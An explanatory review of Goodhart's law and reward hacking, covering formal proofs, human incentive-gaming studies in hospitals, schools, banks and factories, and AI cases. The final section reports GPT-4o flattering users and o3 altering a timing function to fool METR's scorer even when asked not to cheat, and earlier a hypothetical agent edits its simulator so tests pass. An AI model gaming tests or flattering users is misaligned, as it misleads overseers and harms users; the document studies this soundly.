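Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because the robot may neglect the kitchen but cannot raise its score by switching to a less valuable set of rooms. A score that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much. Roughly, a score can safely omit things if their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing it includes.

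Even the safe score fails once the robot can choose how often to clean each room. If it cleans the attic one day in ten and does nothing else, its average score and average true reward are both 0.1. If it cleans only the kitchen, every day, its true reward is 1 but its score is 0, so the score ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. If the delegate can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction, an unhackable score must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equal. As with Baker's arrows, the true reward and the score each define a direction, because average reward is a sum over actions, each weighted by how often the delegate takes it. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change in behaviour raises the score and lowers the true reward. The result still holds if we consider only nearly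 optimal policies. But with a finite list of policies, there is always at least one unhackable score that doesn't just copy the true ranking.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their standard is arguably too strict. One badly ranked pair of policies makes a score hackable, even if no delegate would ever switch from one to the other. For example, a dishwashing robot might in principle have a policy that solves climate change but leaves the plates dirty. The existence of that policy makes a score based on clean dishes hackable, but it isn't a reason to distrust the score.

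In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that a definition almost every score fails cannot separate reasonable scores from absurd ones. They also want a threshold below which the result counts as reward hacking. Their definition, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), requires the score to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when the policy with the highest score earns less true reward than the reference policy.

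In the example with 10 units, take (1, 1) as the reference. A delegate that ended at (9.5, 0.5) would leave the principal with 1.56, which is less than she had at (9, 1) but more than she started with, so it isn't reward hacking on this definition. Ending at (9.9, 0.1) just qualifies, because it leaves her slightly worse off than at the start. The looser definition is closer to what a principal usually wants to know, which is whether she would have been better off leaving things alone.

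A small error in a score can do great damage. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a goal worth a large amount M, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. It can also wait at an intermediate point, which matters as a step towards the goal. Suppose the score is correct except that it gives M/20 for each period at the intermediate point. Waiting there then gives a higher average score over time than repeatedly reaching the goal, so the policy that maximises the score is to wait there for ever.

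### What happened when researchers turned up the pressure

These definitions and proofs don't show how often the true outcome rises and then falls in practice. Gao and colleagues measured one such case in 2022, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train such models, people choose between pairs of answers and developers train a *reward model* to predict those choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly.

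Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model instead. They treated the preferences of this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable settings), as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To track how far behaviour had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two systems give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold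 reward closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α is the initial benefit of optimisation and β is the rate at which further optimisation erodes it. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the chosen answers are no better than the model's initial ones. The researchers based the first formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results at 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons slowed the decline.

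They think extremal Goodhart explains most of the decline. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

A more capable delegate didn't do more damage in this experiment. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. But for both models, the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues advise against extrapolating from this result. They tried only two sizes and considered none of their models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

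*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that later work found similar curves in newer methods. Models trained directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, also get worse under heavy optimisation, sometimes before training has gone through the data once. The survey credits Wolf and colleagues with finding that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slowed the decline, but each round helped less than the last. Reward models that reason before scoring did better on validation tests than those that score directly, but this advantage shrank, and often reversed, once developers used them to train other models.

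The experiments don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that the eventual decline is a "structural guarantee" of optimising a simplified objective. In Gao and colleagues' study, another reward model with the same type of architecture as the proxies stood in for the true outcome, and all the main results come from one set of tasks. There are also known conditions under which the decline never happens.

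### Rare and enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) attributes the difference to the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. In a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, the probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly, and occasionally one error is far larger than all the others.

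Suppose the agency ranks contractors by days saved, and a clerk types the wrong year on one form. That contractor appears to have saved 370 days and goes to the top of the list. If all the errors were normally distributed, a higher score would always predict a better contractor. But if the errors are independent of true value and heavy-tailed, with a sufficiently heavier tail than true value has, extremely high scores come mainly from extreme errors. As the agency raises the score it demands, the average true value of the contractors who pass then falls back to the average for all contractors.

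Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard. During RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a *base policy*, a known way of acting. They hope the score will be reliable as long as the system stays close to that policy. But a system can stay close by behaving normally almost all the time, and still very rarely produce an answer that mistakenly gets an enormous score.

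For example, if one answer in a hundred scores 1,000, the average score rises by about 10. If one answer in 100,000 scores a million, the average rises by the same amount, but the system behaves almost exactly like the base policy. Suppose the base policy has a 1/t² chance of scoring above t. The divergence is then just under 0.1 in the first case and less than 0.0002 in the second. By making the high-scoring answers rarer and their scores more extreme, the system can reach any average score for a negligible penalty, without being any more useful. This doesn't work if the errors are normally distributed, because the base policy would almost never give such answers and the penalty for adding them would be huge.

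Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, although it shows optimisation to be useless rather than harmful. They also prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes true value grow without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which form applies.

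Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models to find out which case real ones belong to. They scored tens of thousands of text sequences, some random and some written by a language model, and also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. One test on random text was ambiguous, but overall the scores looked light-tailed. The best sequence from the search scored only modestly higher than ordinary answers, and the base policy would almost never have produced it.

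This is reassuring about two fairly small models, but the authors doubt that it settles much. Heavy tails are common elsewhere, so future scores may have them. The encouraging theorem also requires errors to be independent of true value, and the authors think real errors probably aren't. Making an answer longer, for instance, can raise its score but make the answer worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises Goodhart's law without assuming independence.

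### Outcome scores and very capable delegates

In most of the results so far, a principal who picks a poor score loses value or wastes effort. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when she should expect a disaster. They consider what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes and don't judge the delegate's actions directly.

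Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best average result from a policy chosen with no information about the world or about what the principal wants. A typical example is an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best average result when a fully informed delegate maximises a reward function unrelated to the principal's wishes. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might make the world uninhabitable for people. They assume that V̄ is far below V₀, set a safety threshold V† between the two, at least half a standard deviation above V̄, and call any result below that threshold catastrophic.

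Their main theorem gives the least amount of information about the true reward that a score must contain if a fully capable delegate is to stay above the threshold. In bits, it is

(1/p) × D,

where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable delegate could bring about any particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V† and the other with probability V̄ plus half a standard deviation. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Naming one safe outcome is no use if the delegate can't reach it, so the score needs a long list of alternatives.

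The bound can be manageable or enormous, depending on the numbers. If V† is 0.5, the second coin's probability is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits and the bound is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues have much larger figures in mind for an AI agent that maintains an electricity company's software, where an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe score might need millions or billions of them. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

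In the same example, the danger could come from the agent's competence. If the score rewards avoiding power cuts and passing simulation tests, a capable agent might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". They let the delegate trade off its score against its distance from the best uninformed policies, with weight λ on the score. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some score and some λ above zero for which the delegate does better than V₀, as long as the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The theorem shows that a suitable amount of optimisation pressure exists, but not how the designer can find it.

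### What the proofs assume

The results about ruinous losses assume a delegate that optimises thoroughly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot pushes the score to its limit, and Marklund and colleagues' delegate knows its environment and picks the best policy available. A human contractor gets tired and stops when raising the score further isn't worth the effort. Developers often stop training an AI system early and freeze its settings before use. Marklund and colleagues accept that a frozen system isn't explicitly optimising anything, but they leave open whether it might still behave as if it were.

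So the proofs are poor forecasts of what today's delegates will do. They are more useful as a warning against inferring safety from past performance, because moderate optimisation may produce only gains. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which true reward rose with the score for some time and then suddenly collapsed.

A severe loss is also possible only if something valuable can get much worse. Building codes, insurers and rival firms limit how bad a kitchen can get, so a delegate that cannot get past those limits can do only limited damage. A severe loss is more plausible when the delegate can weaken the limits, like the agent that edits its own simulator.

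Marklund and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one flooded kitchen is bad would reveal nothing about any other flooded kitchen. People's values aren't like that, and the paper extends the theorem to groups of outcomes, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. It argues that the required information could still be immense, because a group may be as hard to reach as a single outcome. That holds in the special case it analyses, in which either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. But it is usually much easier to produce some dry kitchen than one exact dry kitchen, and the bound on the required information falls as groups get easier to reach. How far it falls for realistic values is an open question.

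*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that earlier papers on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, do not directly address which models would be informative about the law's most extreme version, in which optimisation leads to human extinction. A theorem proved in one of these models may be correct but not apply to the real world.

The last assumption is that the principal never changes the score. Homeowners, managers and AI developers do revise their scores, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising the score can remove the guarantee of loss. In the example with 10 units, a principal who notices the neglect at (9, 1) can start scoring s₂ instead. A delegate who wastes nothing will then move resources back, and she gets the best possible result if she stops him at (5, 5).

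In the general version, the principal must score whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity, and update the score before the world has changed much. The delegate must also be efficient, meaning that it takes from an omitted attribute only to raise a scored one. If the delegate might destroy things for no gain, the only strategy with a guarantee is to switch it off immediately.

Gao and colleagues estimate how much revising the reward model could help in RLHF. If developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh feedback at each stage, their formula predicts an extra gold reward of βd log k. This prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage, and the retraining does not change regressional error.

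All of this depends on the principal seeing the neglected attribute in time, and she probably left it out of the score because she couldn't measure it. If a leak takes eight years to appear, the homeowner can revise her score every week of the job and still not learn about it. The delegate must also leave her able to revise the score. A contractor on a six-week job meets this condition more easily than a capable system that earns more if the score isn't revised.

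## Scored delegates in hospitals, schools, banks and factories

To find out whether a bonus has harmed something the score doesn't measure, a researcher has to measure that thing separately, ideally without the workers knowing. The few studies that do this have found delegates neglecting unscored work, picking easy cases, shifting results between periods, and making results up.

### Neglecting what nobody counts

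*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports a factory experiment that comes close to the conditions of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The experiment covered 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China, who did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices and fitting parts into clocks. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked at most one item in twenty for quality and kept no record of who had made it. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every item and traced each defect to a worker.

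After a baseline round, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received one that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. The bonuses were about 40 per cent of base pay.

Output rose above the baseline by about 9 per cent with the encouraging letter and 26 per cent with the bonus. The average defect rate was 0.9 per cent in the baseline round, 1.2 per cent with the letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus. Hong and colleagues compared each worker with herself and estimated that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72 per cent relative to the letter.

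The direction of that result is more trustworthy than its size. About a quarter of the working hours had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every defect rate before taking logs, which exaggerates the step from no defects to one. They report that the size of the added number doesn't affect their conclusions and that the unadjusted rates point the same way, but the raw averages suggest that the defect rate rose by only about a third. Output rose enough that the factories still produced more sound items, though they may have lost money if a faulty clock costs much more than a good one earns.

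Most of the increase in defects came from workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. Compared with the letter, the bonus raised their output by 29 per cent and their defect rate by 97 per cent. Among workers already on piece rates, output rose by less than 4 per cent and defects did not change significantly. In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also report a statistically significant trade-off between output and quality only for workers on flat wages.

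The two groups worked for different firms and did different tasks, so something other than their usual pay may explain the contrast. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing about as much as they could. If so, any harm that piece rates did to quality had happened before the inspectors arrived.

Earlier tests of the multitask model had mostly found small trade-offs or none, and Hong and colleagues think this is because the principal could often see the unscored work. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, Hossain and List offered quantity bonuses for tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees at an economics journal to submit their reports on time. The referees worked faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. But their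 comments to the papers' authors, who didn't know who the referees were, got slightly shorter.

So a delegate may take care over unscored work if the principal can see it and he expects to keep working for her. The Fujian workers had less reason to take such care, and they probably saw the bonus as a one-time chance. Each session lasted only about three days, too short to show whether a permanent bonus would do more or less damage.

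### Choosing easy cases

A delegate who can choose which work to accept can improve his average without doing the work any better. From December 1990, New York State published the death rate of each hospital's patients after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Analysts adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon knows more about a patient than any database records. Two patients with diabetes may look the same in the records even though one has a much worse case.

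*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two other reasons for a surgeon to avoid the sickest patients. Healthy patients do almost as well with a mediocre surgeon as with an excellent one, so a mediocre surgeon who takes only healthy patients becomes hard to identify. The published figures also rest on small numbers of operations, so a few unlucky deaths can put a careful surgeon at the bottom of the table, even if the adjustment for illness is perfectly fair. In a survey the study cites, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

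Dranove and colleagues needed a group of patients whom hospitals could not select, so they studied elderly people admitted with a heart attack, who are usually taken to the nearest available hospital whatever its ranking. Their records covered about 1.8 million such patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994, including those who did not have surgery. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

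Bypass patients in the two states became healthier than those elsewhere, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart-attack patients as a whole showed no such shift. Their chance of having a bypass rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13 per cent, but all the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital the year before.

The sicker patients had more second heart attacks, and their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4 per cent. Their death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points assuming the New York report cards took effect in 1993, but showed no clear change assuming they took effect in 1991. More of the severely ill reached teaching hospitals, and healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions, but Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards made patients worse off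 overall, at a higher cost.

Because only two states published report cards, it is hard to rule out that another change there at the same time explains the results. The harm to sicker patients persists, though, when the comparison is limited to three neighbouring states and when the analysis allows for an existing trend. The data end within four years of the first report card. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might improve or leave, which could change the balance of harm and benefit.

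Law schools, like surgeons, can improve their scores through selection. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes law schools that cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test score, which counts towards a magazine ranking. The median rises without any student learning more law.

### Moving results in time

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the US government paid local centres to train poor and unemployed people. Congress wanted to reward centres for how much they improved trainees' job prospects. Reliable estimates of that improvement were too expensive, so the Department of Labor used quicker measures, such as the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left the programme or 13 weeks later. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) reports that the awards averaged 7 per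 cent of a centre's budget and exceeded half in one case.

Two details of the scoring gave centres a reason to choose carefully when to close cases. A trainee counted only once the centre had officially closed the case, and the centre earned an award only if its average for the year passed a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 60 per cent, and a centre has eight former trainees who finished their courses but have not found work. Neither closing their cases now nor waiting helps them find work, but the choice can affect the centre's award. If 66 of the 100 people it has already discharged have jobs, closing the eight cases lowers its rate from 66 to 61 per cent, so it still gets the award and starts the next year without those cases. If only 61 have jobs, closing the cases would lower the rate to 56 per cent, so the centre keeps them open until July, when the new year begins. If only 50 have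 jobs, this year's award is already lost, and the centre may as well close the cases now.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) found that training centres reported outcomes strategically to increase their awards. They also tested whether this was harmless bookkeeping or took staff time and other resources away from useful work, and concluded that it hurt the programme's true goal. The economist Smith reviewed the wider evidence and found that the performance standards encouraged gaming and did little to increase the programme's effect on employment and earnings.

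Quarterly targets cause the same trouble in companies. Ederer and colleagues cite work by Larkin on software salespeople whose commission rates rose steeply with their quarterly sales. Larkin estimated that the salespeople gave away 6 to 8 per cent of revenue in discounts to get customers to sign in the quarter that was best for the salespeople's pay. The principal could see every price and date, but she couldn't tell which discounts the customers would have insisted on anyway.

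### Making up the results

In 1996 Chicago's school district began putting schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and holding back pupils in certain grades who failed a standardized test. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers who had changed their pupils' answers.

Jacob and Levitt combined two signs of cheating. One was a jump in a class's scores that reversed the next year, since real learning should mostly last. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils in a class giving the same run of answers, especially to hard questions at the end of the test. Either sign can occur by chance, but the two rarely occur together. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that the frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly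 small changes in incentives.

This is a lower limit because the method catches only clumsy cheating. A teacher who changed a few scattered answers on each paper would probably escape. The method could also in principle flag innocent teachers, so in 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt arrange a second test in more than a hundred classrooms, with outsiders in charge of the answer sheets. The suspected classes lost most of their earlier gains, while classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept theirs.

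Managers at the US bank Wells Fargo set branch employees demanding targets for the number of products they sold to each customer. This number was a proxy for how much of their banking customers chose to do with Wells Fargo. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that employees had opened accounts without customers' permission and moved money into them so that the accounts would count towards their targets. The bank identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised, and later raised its estimate to a total of up to 3.5 million accounts.

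Employees called these practices "gaming", according to the Department of Justice, which reached a $3 billion settlement with the bank in 2020. Senior managers had known of the problem since 2002. The bank fired thousands of employees for it but kept the targets until 2016. It also promoted its sales per household to investors as evidence of success, which fits Goodhart's remark that authorities may ignore manipulation of a target they want to see met.

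The Wells Fargo findings are weaker evidence about incentives than the Chicago study, because "may not have been authorised" is a broad category and there is no identical bank with lower targets for comparison. But meeting a target is the only obvious reason for an employee to open an account that nobody wanted and that brought the bank almost no business.

Checking is more likely to stop falsification than the other responses, because a forged answer sheet has no innocent explanation, whereas a surgeon who turns down a sick patient can say he used his judgement, and often he has. A later experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat also suggests that checking can help stop falsification.

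### Did English hospital targets work?

From 2001 the English government gave hospitals public ratings of zero to three stars, based largely on waiting times. Chief executives of hospitals that did badly could lose their jobs. Reported waits fell sharply.

In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) questioned how much of this improvement was real. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new outpatients partly by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Incident reports showed that at least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some of their recorded times. Bevan and Hood complained that nobody had checked the data systematically enough to know whether gaming cancelled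 out the improvement.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland, which has a similar public health service but did not adopt the same targets and sanctions. They found that the English policy reduced waiting times. They also looked for the expected harm, but found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or that patients left hospital in worse health.

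These findings are compatible. Propper and colleagues provide good evidence that the targets did not do widespread damage of the kinds the study measured, but the Bristol case shows that a local disaster could still happen. A national average would hardly move if one eye hospital delayed its follow-up appointments, and measures of patients' health at discharge would miss someone who went blind waiting for an appointment.

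A separate target required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimate that it cut affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and their death rate by 14 per cent, though it also led doctors to admit more people to hospital. They attribute the lower death rate to the shorter waits. On this evidence, the target distorted medical decisions but still saved lives, probably because waiting in an emergency department is itself dangerous. A score can be worth having even when delegates game it, if it captures a large part of the true objective.

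### Did readmission penalties cost lives?

Since October 2012, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has reduced payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. The penalties first applied to heart failure, heart attack and pneumonia. Better care can prevent a readmission, but so can sending a patient home from the emergency department when he should have been admitted, and a patient who dies at home does not count as a readmission.

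Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2018) studied about 115,000 heart-failure patients at 416 hospitals. After the readmission penalties began, readmissions fell, but the share of patients who died within a year of discharge rose from 31.3 per cent to 36.3 per cent. The penalties may not have caused the rise, because the study had no comparison group of hospitals without penalties, and patients admitted in later years may have been sicker in ways the records missed.

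Wadhera and colleagues (2018) studied a much larger sample of 8.3 million hospital stays. After allowing for the earlier trend, they found that deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose for heart failure and pneumonia but not for heart attack. For heart failure the extra rise was about a quarter of a percentage point, far less than one would expect from Gupta and colleagues' figures. When they counted the 30 days from admission, and so included deaths in hospital, they found no significant increase for any of the three conditions. One possible explanation is that hospitals were sending more dying patients home or to hospices, so deaths that would have happened in hospital happened after discharge.

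Khera and colleagues (2018) also found that deaths after discharge had been rising for heart failure, but the rise had started before the programme and did not speed up when Congress announced the penalties or when they took effect. The dispute is therefore largely about what would have happened without the programme. Because it applied to almost all the hospitals in question at once, there is no comparable group of hospitals outside it.

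Hospitals may also have changed less than the readmission figures imply. Ody and colleagues (2019) found that about half of the apparent fall in readmissions came from a change in billing rules, which let hospitals record more diagnoses for each patient. The same patients then looked sicker on paper, so the expected number of readmissions went up and the adjusted rate came down. If hospitals changed less, a large increase in deaths is harder to explain. On balance, the evidence justifies concern about heart-failure patients, but it doesn't establish that the penalties caused deaths.

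### When the unscored work improved too

The clearest evidence that scoring can work comes from rural government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) randomly chose 200 of 300 schools to offer teachers a bonus for improving their pupils' average scores in mathematics and language. The other 100 schools carried on as before. Some bonuses depended on the scores of the teacher's own pupils and others on those of the whole school. The bonuses averaged only about 3 per cent of annual pay.

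After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. The mathematics gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. Pupils in the bonus schools also did better in science and social studies, by 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, although teachers got no bonus for those subjects. The multitask model usually predicts that unrewarded subjects will suffer. If the bonus had weakened teachers' own wish to teach well, the effect should have shown in those subjects.

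The measure is part of the explanation. Outsiders ran the tests, so it was hard to alter the answers, and many questions required understanding, not just recall. The bonus depended on pupils' average improvement from their starting points, so a teacher gained little by concentrating on the best pupils. The scheme also had no single pass mark like the one that made the last few trainees so valuable to an American job centre.

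The situation in the schools probably mattered at least as much. Teachers were often absent or not teaching, so they could spend more time on mathematics without taking it from science. Spare time can't be the whole explanation, because the flat-wage workers in Fujian also had some and the quality of their work still fell. The tasks in the Indian schools also appear to have complemented each other, at least in their effect on pupils. A child who reads better can learn more from a science book, whereas packing alarms faster doesn't make the packing more careful.

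A similar experiment in Kenya had less impressive results. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools, half of which offered teachers prizes based on exam results. Pupils scored higher on the exams that determined the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers held more preparation sessions, but they did not come to school more often or set more homework. Hong and colleagues reasonably cite both experiments as cases in which performance pay raised the rewarded results without hurting the unrewarded ones, but the lack of improvement on other exams in Kenya suggests that much of the gain came from practice for the exam.

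### Where researchers looked

Earlier researchers who studied New York's report cards had looked at patients who had a bypass, found that fewer of them were dying, and credited the report cards with a dramatic improvement in care. When Dranove and colleagues analysed their own data in the same way, they got a similar result, with deaths within a year of surgery falling by about 1 percentage point. They found the harm only when they included patients who had not had surgery.

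Any study that looks only at the score, or only at the cases counted in it, can make the same mistake. The Fujian factories' own records would have shown a successful bonus scheme, and Chicago's test results would have made some teachers look remarkably good. In Fujian, the researchers found the damage because they paid for a second measurement that the workers did not control. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt found it by examining patterns in individual answers, and the supervised retest then supported their suspicions. Findings of no harm have the same limit. Muralidharan and Sundararaman tested science and could report that it did not suffer, but they would not have noticed if teachers had stopped doing something that no test covers.

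This makes it hard to estimate how common the harm is. Most organisations that score their delegates never make these checks, and researchers tend to check where they already suspect a problem. Published studies may therefore overrepresent failures, while failures that nobody suspected go uncounted.

Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose a check that an organisation could apply more routinely. The organisation measures the correlation between a proxy and the true goal before it rewards anyone for the proxy, and again afterwards. If the correlation falls, delegates are probably gaming the proxy. Data from a public-sector organisation fitted that pattern. The check needs an independent measure of the true goal, at least for a sample. It can also miss harm, as in the kitchen example, where the score and the true value stayed perfectly correlated although the bonus misdirected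 the contractor's effort.

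## AI agents scored by tests, users and evaluators

A researcher who suspects a surgeon or a teacher of gaming usually has to infer it from patterns in the results, but AI agents leave much fuller evidence. Their developers can store every command an agent gives, and often its *chain of thought*, the notes that many current systems write before they act. They can also repeat a task many times and change one sentence of the instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a boat-racing agent from 2016 that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. More recent agents write software and advise the public, so their gaming matters more.

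### Ratings from users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly frank account of how the company came to release the update.

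OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In terms of Baker's arrows, the new signal changed the direction of the whole score. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it published no figures that separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes.

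Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company followed the users' reactions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

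The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured approval, partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had just become a training signal, so the model passed by pleasing users, as it had been trained to do. Only the testers were judging something other than approval. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so this case alone doesn't show that their unease is a reliable warning. A company that held back every model that felt slightly off might release very little.

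User ratings don't establish that users got what they wanted, because a person rates an answer moments after reading it, when she knows whether it was pleasant but not yet whether quitting her job was a good idea. Some of the evidence that changed OpenAI's mind over the following weekend was user feedback, which revealed a problem that the company's pre-launch averages had not shown. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good.

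In a milder case from 2026, a small error in a score spread from some models to others. OpenAI had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, and Rogero reports that it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned creatures more often. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT came to mention creatures so often that it looked like an obsession.

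### Tests marked by a program

Programmers check software with short test programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. These tests are a convenient way to score a coding agent because they take few resources to run and need no human judgement. They are also easy to game, since an agent that can edit the code can often edit the tests or find a way to pass them without solving the problem.

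In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that leading models were gaming the scoring on its own tasks. The models included OpenAI's o3, and the tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions one method from METR's report, in which a model altered the function that tells the time in order to trick the scoring program.

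METR also tried asking the model to stop, but none of the requests came close to solving the problem. In the figures Rogero reproduces, the model gamed the task in 80 per cent of runs with the original instructions and in 80 per cent when METR added "Please do not cheat." Asking it not to reward hack reduced the rate to 70 per cent, as did a longer plea explaining that researchers would use the work to fight Alzheimer's disease. When METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95 per cent. All five figures are multiples of five, so METR may have run each version only 20 times. If so, 70 and 80 per cent differ by two runs, and the sample is too small to conclude with confidence that asking for intended methods increased gaming.

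Smaller replications found similar behavior. In *Reproducing METR’s RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, o3 gamed a similar task in all ten runs, according to an AI judge. Clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction that described more of the situation reduced the count to three. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in four staged scenarios and found that o3 gamed by far the most, often after being told not to. The ranking warrants some caution because the judge was one of Anthropic's Claude models, as were three of the five models tested.

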